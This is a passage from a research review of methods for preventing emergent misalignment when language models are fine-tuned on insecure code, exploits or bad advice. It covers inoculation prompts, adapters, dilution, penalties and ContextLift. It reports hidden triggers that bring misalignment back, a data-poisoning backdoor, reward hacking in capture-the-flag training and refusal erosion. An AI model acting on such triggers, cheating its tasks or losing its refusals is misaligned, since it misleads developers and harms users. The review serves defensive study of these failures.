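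A similar problem appeared with the dataset of answers matching Hitler's life. The instruction added during training asked for an unexpected character when role-playing. Nine of ten training runs suppressed the Hitler persona when there was no system prompt. With the training instruction restored, the models called themselves Hitler nearly 100% of the time, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could also bring out the persona. When the training instruction was instead about answering as a well-known person from the twentieth century, only very similar prompts brought out the persona. The choice of training instruction can therefore determine how easily someone triggers the behaviour by accident.

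Dubiński and colleagues next tested whether SFT becomes safer when it is more like Anthropic's reinforcement learning. They trained models to answer trivia questions wrongly, with an instruction to do so and to answer everything else truthfully. Some models learned from their own answers (on-policy data) and some from another model's. So that models could still learn something from their own answers, the researchers removed every answer containing a word that began with "a". In a separate test with a longer instruction, they added written reasoning. The table shows how often the trained models gave misaligned answers to the EM questions when given the training instruction.

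| Model | Training answers | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Written by Qwen3-32B | 21.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Written by GPT-4.1 | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Written by Qwen3-32B without reasoning | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Written by Qwen3-32B with reasoning, which the researchers then removed | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Written by Qwen3-32B with reasoning, which the researchers kept | 3.1% |

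Obedience can't explain these rates, because the instruction asked for wrong answers only to trivia questions. When trained on its own answers, GPT-4.1 showed no misalignment under a harmless variant of the instruction or under its opposite, so on-policy data stopped the cues a user is most likely to include by chance from triggering misalignment. However, on-policy data isn't a dependable fix, since it greatly reduced conditional misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1 but did not help Qwen3-32B.

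The reasoning result is encouraging but a little puzzling. When a model first writes "the user wants a wrong answer", that reasoning explains the answer more fully than a short instruction could. Yet most of the fall, from 18.4% to 6.3%, occurred even though the researchers had deleted the reasoning before training. They suggest that the empty reasoning tags left in the text may have had some effect. Answers written after reasoning may also differ in other ways.

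The same weakness appears with bad security advice. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, used the instruction about a malicious assistant while training Qwen2.5-7B on five kinds of bad advice, one of them about security. On average, the models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training instruction. Some of that increase must come from the models simply following the instruction, but prompts that merely asked for unusual tips also increased misalignment.

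Kwon and colleagues also tried to predict which prompts would lead to misaligned answers by comparing the model's internal activity just before it answered with its average activity on the training prompts. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this similarity correlated at 0.89 with the rate of misaligned answers, compared with 0.67 for similarity between the texts of the prompts. In a model twice the size, the figures were 0.77 and 0.51. The researchers chose the layer with the highest correlation, which probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Even so, the result would help explain why a prompt about secure code can trigger misaligned answers from a model trained to be malicious, although it shares little wording with the training prompts.

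One remedy is to show the model examples of good behaviour without the instruction. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) call their version stratified inoculation in *Don't Inoculate Everything*. They set aside the 5% of records that contained the wanted skill and no bad behaviour, paired them with varied ordinary prompts, and repeated them until they made up 25% of training. The remaining records kept the inoculation prompt. Across six experiments, the method reduced the bad behaviour under ordinary prompts and on average preserved more of the wanted skill than inoculating every record. It also lowered EM in all three experiments involving harmful advice.

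Misbehaviour increased substantially when flawed answers were mistakenly put in the clean group, but giving clean answers the inoculation prompt made little difference. A security developer using this method should therefore treat doubtful records as flawed. Dymkiewicz and colleagues give well-documented code with a vulnerability as an example of a record that could be misclassified, but they did not test it.

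### Inoculation adapters

An instruction can only help if the model understands it and is willing to follow it. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replaced the instruction with a small set of additional weights that produces the bad behaviour directly. They used LoRA, a common technique that leaves a model's original weights W alone and trains a much smaller addition, called an adapter. Their method has three steps:

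1. Train one adapter, A, on examples of the unwanted behaviour alone. These can come from an unrelated subject.
2. Freeze A, attach it to the model, and train a second adapter, B, on the real dataset. The model now runs with the weights W + A + B, but only B can change.
3. Discard A and use the model with W + B.

A already supplies the bad behaviour in the second step, so B has less of it to learn. In one experiment, Riché and colleagues wanted a model to learn to answer in French from a dataset of dangerous advice about extreme sports. They trained A on 5,000 ordinary chat questions whose answers another model had rewritten to be badly misaligned. The finished model used French about as much as one trained with an inoculation prompt and was less misaligned.

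The adapters had the clearest advantage over inoculation prompting in three experiments where no instruction could bring out the unwanted behaviour. In one, the behaviour was writing in a cipher the model did not know. In another, it was producing hate speech, which the model refused to do. The third used a base model that followed instructions poorly. The adapters were among the best methods at suppressing the behaviour on these tasks, and inoculation prompting was among the weakest. In the cipher experiment, the training data contained only enciphered French, yet the models learned to answer in ordinary French without reliably learning the cipher.

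The basic adapter also left fewer and weaker accidental triggers than inoculation prompting did, but on average it preserved less of the wanted behaviour. Two variants that learn when to turn the adapter down preserved more of the wanted behaviour than the basic version, but they suppressed less of the unwanted behaviour and left more triggers. Averaged over nine experiments, the three versions offered better compromises than the four older methods tested alongside them, but the confidence intervals were too wide to show by how much.

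None of the nine experiments used security data, but in principle the approach suits an exploit corpus, because a developer could train A on malicious conversation unrelated to hacking. A would then contain the bad character but not the technical skill, which B would still have to learn.

### Whether to use inoculation on security data

Inoculation makes most sense for answers that contain a deliberate flaw or an attack. Much of a security corpus, such as verdicts, explanations and repairs, probably doesn't need it. A developer who can't separate the two kinds of data could inoculate everything at fairly low risk. Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of the intended skill when they used the method on clean data, although one of their models became worse at following instructions.

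The case for this method is fairly good when the training data is deliberately insecure code. It adds one sentence to each record and leaves the answers unchanged, and in GPT-4.1 it removed nearly all the EM that the usual questions detect. However, companies rarely run a security assistant without a system prompt. They are likely to include a statement that the assistant writes secure code, which is among the prompts that brought EM back. A developer should at least ask the model the EM questions under the exact system prompt that the product will use.

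Inoculation could also weaken refusals, since it trains a model to follow bad instructions. Wichers and colleagues found that it made two of the six models they tested more likely to misbehave on request, and one of those two also complied more with harmful requests in general. Tan and colleagues saw a slight increase in harmful answers that was not statistically significant, and they suggest inoculating before a model's safety training instead of after it. A company that starts from someone else's finished model would find this hard to do unless it adds its own safety training.

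The evidence for this method is strongest when a developer trains a model on capture-the-flag puzzles by reinforcement learning. The model writes its own attempts, usually reasons first, and may find ways to get the flag without solving the puzzle. Telling it during training that any route to the flag is acceptable would closely match what Anthropic did. But permission can also make a model cheat sooner, so it may learn less about breaking into systems. Fixing the puzzle's loopholes is better where possible. In Jose and Stastny's experiments, models trained on a version without loopholes could not cheat and showed no rise in misalignment.

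## Diluting flawed data or training on good data afterwards

A developer can also leave the flawed records as they are and add ordinary good data, either by mixing the two in a single training run (dilution) or by training on the good data afterwards. Many companies will do one or both anyway, because a security assistant also has to handle ordinary conversation. In GPT-4o trained on insecure code, either method nearly eliminates the EM that the usual questions detect, but some of it comes back when a prompt resembles the flawed data.

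### The early evidence from OpenAI

Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples and varied the share of incorrect answers. Mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the code answers were insecure, but it took only 25% incorrect answers with health advice. The researchers do not treat 25% as a safe limit, because earlier work on data poisoning changed models' behaviour with much smaller shares. In their own experiments, the "toxic persona" feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero.

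Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) also found in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* that GPT-4o's alignment hardly changed when they mixed correct code with incorrect code. This result adds only a little support, because the paper contradicts itself about how much bad data a model can tolerate.

Wang and colleagues then tried to repair a version of GPT-4o that they had misaligned by training it on insecure code. Training it on 120 examples of secure code reduced misalignment to 0%, according to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025). Training it on correct health advice instead reduced misalignment to 0.5% after 35 weight updates. On a broader set of tests, every kind of misaligned behaviour became less common, though some kinds did not return to their original level within 180 updates.

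The model retrained on secure code wrote insecure code less often than the one retrained on health advice. Wang and colleagues think good data from another subject may mainly suppress the broad misalignment, while good data from the same subject does more to reverse the original training. A security developer may not want a full reversal, since it could remove some of the skill the flawed examples taught.

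Fast recoveries need careful checking. In *An Emergent Mirage*, a Qwen model misaligned by risky financial advice seemed to recover after about 40 good examples and then stayed aligned through a second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the second round misaligned the model again. Length seems unlikely to explain the secure-code result, because secure and insecure answers to the same requests should be about equally long. Length differences could have contributed to the health-advice result.

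### Mixing insecure code with ordinary chat

Dubiński and colleagues tested dilution with the original insecure-code dataset. For the good data, they took user messages from a collection of helpful conversations published by Anthropic and had GPT-4.1 write the answers. They trained three versions of each model at each share of insecure code, then asked the EM questions with and without the Python-string format, the cue for insecure code.

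| Model | Share of insecure code | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, code-like format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

GPT-4o showed almost no misalignment on the plain questions, even when only 10% of its training data was ordinary chat. With the code-like format, cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% lowered its misalignment rate by less than three percentage points. Some misalignment remained with that format even when insecure code made up only 5% of the data.

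Other prompts related to code also brought out misalignment. The researchers put the questions inside a template for a web application, turned them into Python variables to fill in, or added a note that the user was a professional Python programmer. The note had a weaker effect than the templates, but it is the most worrying for a security company because real users will write similar notes.

DeepSeek-V3.1 followed the same pattern with insecure code and with bad security advice. For the security advice, the cue was a request to explain the answer as if to a complete beginner. That request has nothing to do with code, and many people would add it to a question without thinking about it.

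Diluted training data does not always make a model look aligned on plain questions. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, trained Qwen2.5-14B on equal amounts of bad medical advice and ordinary chat, and the model still gave misaligned answers to 28.5% of a wider set of 56 questions. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that adding chat data lowered EM only slightly for some kinds of bad advice and not at all for others. Bad advice may be harder to dilute than insecure code, which would fit the lower threshold that Wang and colleagues found for health advice. But the subject matter can't be the only reason, because DeepSeek-V3.1 looked aligned on plain questions after training on diluted security advice. Epifano also used a training method other researchers had designed to produce strong EM.

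### Good and bad examples of the same form

Insecure code looks very different from ordinary chat, so a model can easily learn to treat the two differently. Dubiński and colleagues therefore built a second dataset in which the good and bad examples were all recipes. Every fish or seafood recipe contained something poisonous, and every other recipe was safe. The poisonous recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the training data.

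The researchers wrote a sea-themed version of each EM question. After training on data with 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% of the time to one who wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. It gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary versions of these questions. It also did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, whereas models with ordinary EM do worse.

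The paper's main text reports no misalignment on ordinary questions, but its appendix shows some for GPT-4.1 even with 10% poisonous recipes, and more at higher shares. For GPT-4.1, good examples of the same form therefore did not fully confine the bad behaviour to questions about fish.

A security corpus could have the same structure by accident. If a developer collected flawed examples in one programming language and sound examples in several others, the language would separate bad records from good ones as reliably as fish did in the recipes. A user might then trigger misaligned answers just by mentioning that language.

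### Training on good data afterwards

Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 of the good chat examples. After 10,000 examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions. Under the code-like format, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate on the plain questions. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under that format.

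The 0.41% rate is small. Three trained models each answered eight questions 100 times, and roughly ten of the 2,400 answers were misaligned. But the pattern recurred in GPT-4.1 and when the good data came from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. In DeepSeek-V3.1, some misalignment remained under the code-like format even after about 43,000 good examples.

Training on good data afterwards seems to have worked much better than dilution against the code cue. For a model trained on the 6,000 insecure examples and then 10,000 good ones, insecure code made up 37.5% of the total training examples. In the mixing experiment, insecure code made up only 20% of the data, yet GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. The comparison is loose because the researchers did not design the two experiments to match, but the gap in results is very large. A developer who can choose the order has some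 reason to put the good data last, and should then check that the model has kept its security skills.

Training on ordinary chat after the flawed data does not always remove misalignment. When Epifano trained the misaligned Qwen model on another 1,712 chat examples, its rate of misaligned answers fell from 28.5% to 14.9%. Training it on the same number of corrected medical answers instead lowered the rate to 2.4%. Epifano did not test for conditional misalignment, so some could remain in either model. Misalignment in agent tasks can also persist after training on chat. Dubiński and colleagues cite MacDiarmid and colleagues' finding that up to 70% of the misalignment from reward hacking remained on some of these tasks after safety training had removed it from chat.

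Later chat training may do less to reverse refusal erosion. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) used data from the same Anthropic collection to repair a version of Llama 3.1 that had learned to give unsafe answers. Its unsafety score fell only from 0.74 to 0.63 in the first round. The most effective repair used the dataset that had caused the damage, with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. If a security company's model has become too compliant, a round of training on friendly conversations may therefore not restore its refusals.

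### Why the two sets of results are compatible

Wang and colleagues' results on plain questions largely agree with those of Dubiński and colleagues. Their conclusions differ because Dubiński and colleagues also asked the questions in a form that resembled the flawed data.

They suggest that flawed examples teach a model both general malice and malice tied to a context, such as requests for code. Good chat examples reduce general malice, because a malicious assistant would be unlikely to write them. They have much less effect on malice that appears only around code, since few of them involve code. Adding chat data therefore removes most of the malice that the plain questions measure but leaves much of the malice tied to code.

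Dilution may still have a real benefit under this explanation. In the original study, with no good data added, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 20% of plain questions and 65% of questions in a coding context. The diluted versions did so less than 0.4% of the time on plain questions and 22–25% of the time under the code-like format. The two studies may not have used exactly the same coding context, but users of a diluted model would very probably see fewer misaligned answers overall. The danger is that its developer sees none and concludes that the problem is gone.

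Averaging over questions can also hide a problem. Averaged over the eight questions, misalignment under the code-like format rose steadily with the share of insecure code, but on some questions, including the wish question, it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. To check whether this pattern was due to chance, Dubiński and colleagues trained six versions instead of three at the 20%, 50% and 90% shares, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the low point did not overlap.

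The average can rise even when the rate on one question falls. Suppose that more insecure code lowers the rate by 10 points on one question and raises it by 3 points on each of the other seven. The average then rises by about 1.4 points. Likewise, a developer who adds good data and sees the average fall could have made the model worse on the question its users ask most.

### When security data is a small part of a large mix

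The share of flawed examples in a training set can be a poor guide to their risk, even when a few thousand exploit records are mixed with hundreds of thousands of ordinary examples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on data containing a hidden trigger that made it comply with harmful requests. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and adding more clean data made little difference. This was a deliberate attack, so the result may not carry over to a security corpus assembled in good faith, but it is still a good reason to count the flawed examples as well as calculate their share. The offensive 15% of RedSage's generated conversations, for instance, comes to roughly 40,000 records.

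A larger share of good data can make a hidden problem worse. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 970 examples of cheating on simple tasks, all with an inoculation prompt. When tested with that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, not much more than the untrained model's 4.3%. The researchers then replaced 80% of the examples with the model's own honest answers to similar tasks, under an ordinary system prompt. Misalignment under the inoculation prompt rose to 15.7%, although only 194 examples of cheating remained. Under the ordinary prompt, it was 4.5%.

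This probably happened because the honest examples taught the model to associate bad behaviour with the inoculation prompt rather than the task. The same effect might explain some of the reversals on individual questions in the mixing experiment.

In a larger experiment with a harmless habit, the researchers instructed a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A model trained on those lists alone never answered Michael in German, but one also trained on 100,000 ordinary lists for other users did so 72% of the time. With that many ordinary lists, the habit appeared only when there were at least about 500 lists for Michael. When his lists made up a very small share of the data, adding more ordinary lists weakened the habit again.

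These experiments used small models, and the misalignment figures are the highest that each run reached during training, so the size of the effect in a commercial model is unknown. But a careful security developer could easily create the same arrangement by putting an inoculation prompt on exploit records and leaving it off similar records about repairs. Stratified inoculation, which deliberately leaves the instruction off clean examples, might have the same side effect. A trial run on the exploit records alone could then show no misalignment while the full mix produces a model with a hidden trigger, so the developer needs to test the model trained on the full mix.

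## Choosing which good examples to add, and alternatives to adding them

Most of the good data in the dilution experiments was ordinary chat, chosen without regard to the flawed examples, and prompts that resembled the flawed data could still bring out misalignment. A developer may get more protection from the same number of examples by choosing them to counteract the flawed ones. A developer can also leave the data alone and change the training procedure to limit broad changes in behaviour.

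### A comparison of defences during training

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared these approaches on the same models and data. They had in mind a company that lets customers fine-tune its model and can't tell whether a customer's data is harmful. They judged each defence by four criteria:

- It prevents EM.
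- It still lets the model learn the narrow flawed behaviour in the data.
- It doesn't stop the model learning harmless tasks.
- It keeps the model's answers coherent.

Letting a model learn flawed behaviour matters for security, because a defence that stops a model from learning to write insecure code might also stop it from learning to write an exploit for a practice system.

One defence adds a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Training then minimises

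L = L_SFT(θ) + λ · D_KL(θ, θ₀),

where L_SFT is the usual fine-tuning loss, θ is the model in training, θ₀ is the original model and λ sets the strength of the penalty. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities for the next token differ, and it is zero when they agree. The training program computes it on the fine-tuning examples themselves. The penalty therefore resists everything the original model would have found unlikely, including the skill the developer wants to teach.

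A similar penalty, called LDIFS, compares the models' internal activity instead of their predictions:

L = L_SFT(θ) + λ · ‖x(θ) − x(θ₀)‖²,

where x is the activity at every fifth layer of the model.

Steering during training uses a persona vector for evil, the same kind of vector that can help screen data. The training program adds a multiple of this vector to the model's internal activity on every example, and the developer removes it when training ends. Like an inoculation prompt, the vector supplies the bad character during training, so the flawed answers push the model less toward developing one.

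Interleaving inserts good examples at a fixed rate throughout the run. Kaczér and colleagues took harmless requests and their answers from WildGuardMix, a publicly available safety dataset, and added them to each training set at 5% of the number of flawed examples, which is 270 good examples for 5,400 flawed ones.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. They then asked each of the eight EM questions in three formats, with GPT-4o-mini as judge. To measure the narrow behaviour, they asked questions like those in the training data. The table shows the share of misaligned answers for the two datasets closest to security.

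| Defence | Insecure code, EM questions | Insecure code, coding questions | Bad security advice, EM questions | Bad security advice, security questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 51.6% | 26.3% | 16.8% |
| KL penalty | 0.4% | 25.7% | 2.0% | 6.6% |
| Penalty on internal activity | 3.6% | 53.0% | 24.4% | 17.7% |
| Steering during training | 0.1% | 51.3% | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Inoculation prompt | 1.9% | 53.2% | 17.9% | 14.7% |
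| Interleaving, random examples | 0.6% | 51.7% | 1.4% | 17.2% |
| Interleaving, selected examples | 0.3% | 52.8% | 1.3% | 18.2% |

The KL penalty and steering prevented most emergent misalignment, but in models trained on bad security advice, they also removed over half of the narrow behaviour. Interleaving prevented as much emergent misalignment and left the narrow behaviour intact.

The effect of the KL penalty depends heavily on its strength. With λ = 0.03 instead of 0.1, the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers to only 0.5% of the EM questions and still wrote flawed code about as often as the unprotected model. At the same setting, the model trained on bad security advice gave misaligned answers to 13.8%. A mild penalty might therefore suit a corpus of vulnerable code better than one of written advice, although insecure code caused little EM in this model even without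 the penalty.

The penalty on internal activity had almost no effect at any strength from 0.01 to 1. That range may have been too low, and a similar but more selective penalty has worked well in other experiments.

The KL penalty also kept the model from learning one of the harmless tasks, which was arithmetic with the meanings of the operators swapped, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Without a defence, the model learned to answer 30–38% of these problems correctly, but with the penalty it got no more than 1%. The penalty did no harm on questions about Faroese texts, which the original model also could not answer in the required form. It is hard to guess which of these tasks is more like learning an unfamiliar attack technique.

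In reinforcement learning, steering stopped a small Qwen model from improving at school maths problems. The model normally went from 66% to 91%, but with steering it stayed at 66% or fell to 38%, depending on the steering strength. Interleaving and an inoculation prompt did not interfere with learning. This is a good reason not to use steering, at least in this form, when training a model on capture-the-flag puzzles by reinforcement learning.

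### Selecting examples by perplexity gap

The selected examples in the table are ones that a misaligned model finds much harder to predict than an aligned model does. Perplexity is a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, and it rises with the average loss per token. For each candidate example d, Kaczér and colleagues computed

s(d) = (L_mis(d) − L_al(d)) / (L_al(d) + ε),

where L_al is the aligned model's average loss on the answer, L_mis is the average loss of several deliberately misaligned models, and ε is a small constant that stops very easy answers from dominating the ranking. Suppose that the aligned model's loss is 1.0 on one answer and the misaligned models average 1.5. Ignoring ε, the score is 0.5. If the losses on another answer are 2.0 and 2.2, it scores only 0.1. Training on the first answer should do more to discourage a bad character, because a bad character predicts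 it so poorly.

Many of the top-ranked answers were refusals, and adding them made the model less coherent, so the researchers dropped any answer with a word such as "sorry" or "cannot" near the start. To imitate a customer with unfamiliar data, they never used a misaligned model trained on the dataset they were defending against. When defending against insecure code, for example, they selected answers using models trained on bad legal, medical and security advice.

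In the 7-billion-parameter model, the selected examples reduced EM by 94% on average over the four datasets. The researchers rank them first because no other option did well on all four criteria. Random examples reduced EM nearly as much on the two security-related datasets, but often made the model less coherent. When the model was trained on bad security advice, 26% of its answers to the EM questions were incoherent with random examples, compared with 15% with selected examples and 19% with no defence.

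The advantage of selection is much less clear in Qwen2.5-32B. Training on bad security advice produced 40.8% misalignment, which fell to 5.7% with 5% selected examples added and 5.3% with 5% random ones. Random prompts with answers written by the original model did about as well (5.3%) and gave the most coherent results of the three. With 50% added data, selection reduced misalignment more than random choice did. Most of these figures come from one training run each, so small differences between methods mean little.

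Without the refusals, the added examples also don't teach the model when to refuse. A security developer worried about refusal erosion would need other data for that, and this comparison did not test refusals.

### Correcting flawed answers

Good examples can also come from correcting the flawed data. Epifano repaired a misaligned model with corrected medical answers, and also tested making corrections before training. In the same mixture of bad medical advice and ordinary chat, he either deleted a quarter of the bad answers or replaced that quarter with correct answers to the same questions.

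Deleting bad answers reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 28.5% to 26.8%, while correcting them reduced it to 19.5%. Deleting half of the bad answers gave a rate of 26.3%, and correcting half gave 14.1%. Rewording bad answers while keeping their bad advice showed no clear benefit, so the improvement seems to come from the corrected content. Deleting the bad answers and adding correct answers to new medical questions gave part of the benefit of correction, with a rate of 23.1%.

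This suggests that a developer who finds a harmful record by screening should try to correct it before considering deletion, unless the record has to contain an attack.

### Putting good answers in the same setting as bad ones

Whether a developer chooses chat examples at random or by perplexity gap, they rarely mention security, so adding them can leave conditional misalignment in place. In *ContextLift*, Mai and Kaczér (2026) treat this as a spurious correlation, a pattern that holds in the training data but that the model shouldn't learn.

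A prompt can be divided into the situation a user describes and the request itself. In a set of bad security advice, every prompt has a security topic and every answer is bad. The interleaved examples have neither security topics nor bad answers. The model is meant to learn to give bad advice when the user asks for security advice, but giving bad advice whenever the user's situation involves security fits the data just as well and is easier to learn. Ordinary good examples can't correct this mistake because none of them combines a security situation with a good answer.

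ContextLift creates such combinations by copying sentences:

1. Take the opening sentences of training prompts, up to the first request. A simple text-matching rule does this, and it found 358 different openings in the security dataset.
2. Take ordinary good examples, and make a copy of each with one of these openings added to the user's message.
3. Leave the good answer unchanged, and interleave both the originals and the copies with the flawed data.

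The results can be odd, as in one copy where a user worries about security alerts on a laptop and then asks for the Instagram account of a character from *Frozen*. But the answer still responds well to the question, and the model is trained on it after a sentence that otherwise leads only to bad advice.

Mai and Kaczér fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 5,400 examples of bad security advice plus 1,080 good examples (20% of the flawed total). With ordinary interleaving, the good examples were 1,080 different chat examples. With ContextLift, they were 540 chat examples and a copy of each, which kept the amount of training the same. The researchers then asked the model the EM questions, both alone and after a sentence on a topic such as changing a company's administrator passwords.

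| Training data | Plain EM questions | EM questions after a security sentence | Security questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 flawed examples | 36.0% | 63.4% | 91.3% |
| With 1,080 ordinary good examples | 1.9% | 18.9% | 93.8% |
| With 540 good examples and 540 copies | 1.2% | 2.6% | 92.9% |

The figures are the shares of coherent answers that the judge found misaligned. The two defences did about equally well on the plain questions, but when a security sentence came before the questions, ContextLift removed most of the misalignment that ordinary interleaving had left, in all three training runs. The model still gave bad security advice when asked for it. The corresponding shares fell from 41.9% to 6.1% for legal advice and from 58.2% to 12.8% for medical advice.

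Many of the remaining misaligned answers are arguably the narrow behaviour in another form. In about three-quarters of the security model's remaining misaligned answers, the model ignored the question and gave bad advice about the security matter the user had mentioned in passing. A real user could easily trigger this, even if it is weak evidence about the model's wider character.

Mai and Kaczér changed only the added sentence to find out what made the copies work. With no added sentence, misalignment was 22.1%, slightly worse than with ordinary interleaving. It was 6.0% with opening sentences from everyday conversations and 2.6% with security sentences. Most of the benefit therefore comes from showing the model good answers after any description of a situation, and the rest comes from the security topic. This only partly fits the spurious-correlation account, because the model seems to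 have learned to associate bad answers with users who describe their circumstances, as well as with users who mention security.

The method also worked when only 10% of the fine-tuning data was flawed, which is closer to a commercial training mix. The researchers combined 600 examples of bad security advice with 5,400 ordinary conversations. After a security sentence, the model gave misaligned answers 11.5% of the time with no further defence, 7.5% with 1,200 ordinary good examples and 2.0% with ContextLift. Across the three advice datasets, only 31 to 77 of the 600 copies carried a sentence from a flawed example, because the rule draws sentences from both good and bad examples. The result for everyday sentences helps explain why so few were enough.

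These experiments used one fairly small model, one interleaving rate and one judge model. The researchers also tried insecure code, but without a defence the model gave misaligned answers only 5.3% of the time on plain questions and 11.8% on cued ones. They considered this effect too weak to test a defence against, so ContextLift is untested on insecure code, the kind of data that started this line of research.

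It may also be hard to apply to that kind of data. The rule needs prompts in which the user describes a situation before asking for something. It matched no prompts in a dataset of contract clauses, so all the copies there were plain duplicates, which do not help against conditional misalignment. Many security records likewise begin with code or a bare request. A developer could write suitable opening sentences by hand, and the everyday sentences suggest these need not match the corpus closely. The method does not cover cues that consist of an output format, such as the Python-string template, unless the training prompts contain them.

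### When good behaviour carries over to the wrong setting

ContextLift assumes that some of the training answers are bad. But training data can also cause problems when every answer is appropriate in its context. For example, the models that learned to encourage sharing research data then gave careless advice about private data. Bakman and colleagues call this context confusion and tested two kinds of added data as remedies.

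General safety data did not reliably help. The researchers added between 500 and 4,000 safe answers from a public dataset to 1,000 examples about research data. Misalignment on the privacy questions stayed high even with four times as many safe answers as research-data examples. But adding 50 good answers to privacy questions brought misalignment back to the original models' level.

The models' internal activity offers a plausible reason. In ordinary EM, the directions associated with misalignment are very similar across datasets, which is consistent with a shared bad character. Bakman and colleagues found that the directions for their three kinds of context confusion were almost unrelated, so general safety data may have had no shared bad character to counteract. If so, steering against an evil persona would probably not help either, although they did not try it.

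The effect also occurs with data that wasn't written for the experiment. The researchers picked 391 examples from Dolly, a public instruction dataset, in which the answer is a choice among options, such as which vehicle to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. Models trained on these examples were more willing to choose among job applicants by age or religion than models trained on 391 random examples from the same dataset.

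Attack techniques learned in exercises may carry over in the same way. The privacy result suggests that a developer who trains on such exercises should add examples from the setting where the technique would be wrong, such as one where the user has no permission to test the system and the assistant declines or asks who owns it. A few dozen of these may help more than thousands of general safety examples.

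None of the datasets covered security, so the experiments do not show that this would work there. The 50 privacy examples came from the same pool as the test questions, so they matched the test much more closely than a developer could expect training examples to match real requests. The tests also measured bad advice given in answer to a question. With exploits, the greater worry is that the model will help someone who asks for an attack, or that an agent will itself attack the wrong system. Adding many refusals could also make the model decline legitimate exercises, so a developer would need to test both settings.

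The hard part is usually knowing which setting to cover. A security company has an advantage here because it can easily guess that techniques from practice systems might carry over to real ones. But it is less likely to foresee, for example, that advice on monitoring a company's computers could turn into advice on monitoring a spouse's.

Good examples can also help after training. When Bakman and colleagues put 2 to 32 good answers from the affected setting into the prompt, most of the misalignment disappeared in nearly every case. Telling the model to pay attention to context had mixed results and sometimes made the misalignment worse. A few worked examples of working only on authorised systems may therefore help more than a system prompt instruction to do so.

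### Blocking particular internal features

A penalty on internal activity can be much more selective than LDIFS. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) penalise only a few features that appear to control misalignment. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on bad financial advice until it was misaligned, then used a sparse autoencoder to find features whose activity had changed. They kept 20 features for which strengthening the change made the original model more misaligned and reversing it made the fine-tuned model less misaligned.

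They then started again from the original model and added a penalty to the training loss. For a feature k that rises with misalignment, it is

λ · max(0, z_k(θ) − z_k(θ₀))²,

averaged over the tokens of the answers, where z_k is the feature's activity. The penalty is zero unless the feature becomes more active than in the original model. Features that fall with misalignment get the mirror image of this formula. The model can otherwise change freely, which is the main difference from a KL penalty.

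At one fairly strong setting, this reduced EM by an average of 93% across six training subjects. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the model learned the narrow behaviour about 4% less well. The features from bad financial advice also worked for the other subjects, so a developer might not need a new search for each dataset. Most of the subjects are forms of bad advice and only one is vulnerable code, from PrimeVul, so the average is weak evidence of how well the method works on vulnerable code.

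When training continued beyond one pass through the data, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties, apparently because the model began using other features that had the same effect. Blocking those features too kept misalignment lower. A developer who makes several passes, as ElZemity and colleagues did with CyberLLMInstruct, can't rely on blocking a fixed set of features.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu report that their method balanced safety and skill better than a KL penalty, steering or inoculation prompts. They did not compare it with interleaving, which did best in the tests by Kaczér and colleagues, or test for conditional misalignment.

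Concept ablation fine-tuning, an earlier method with a similar aim, removes the directions for unwanted concepts from the model's internal activity during training, so that the model can't use them to fit the flawed answers. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Casademunt and colleagues used it to reduce EM about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. A person has to inspect the features of each new model and decide which to remove.

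### Stopping early and training more gently

The easiest changes are to the training settings. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training on insecure code and found that the models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. In the seven runs that produced emergent misalignment, the last copy without significant misalignment had learned 93% of the task on average (range 75% to 100%). For DeepSeek-V3.1, that copy came after only 8 of 40 weight updates.

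OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not let the researchers stop training GPT-4o early, so they reduced the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, to 0.03 times the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the insecure-coding skill. They tried only one reduced rate, so a better one may exist.

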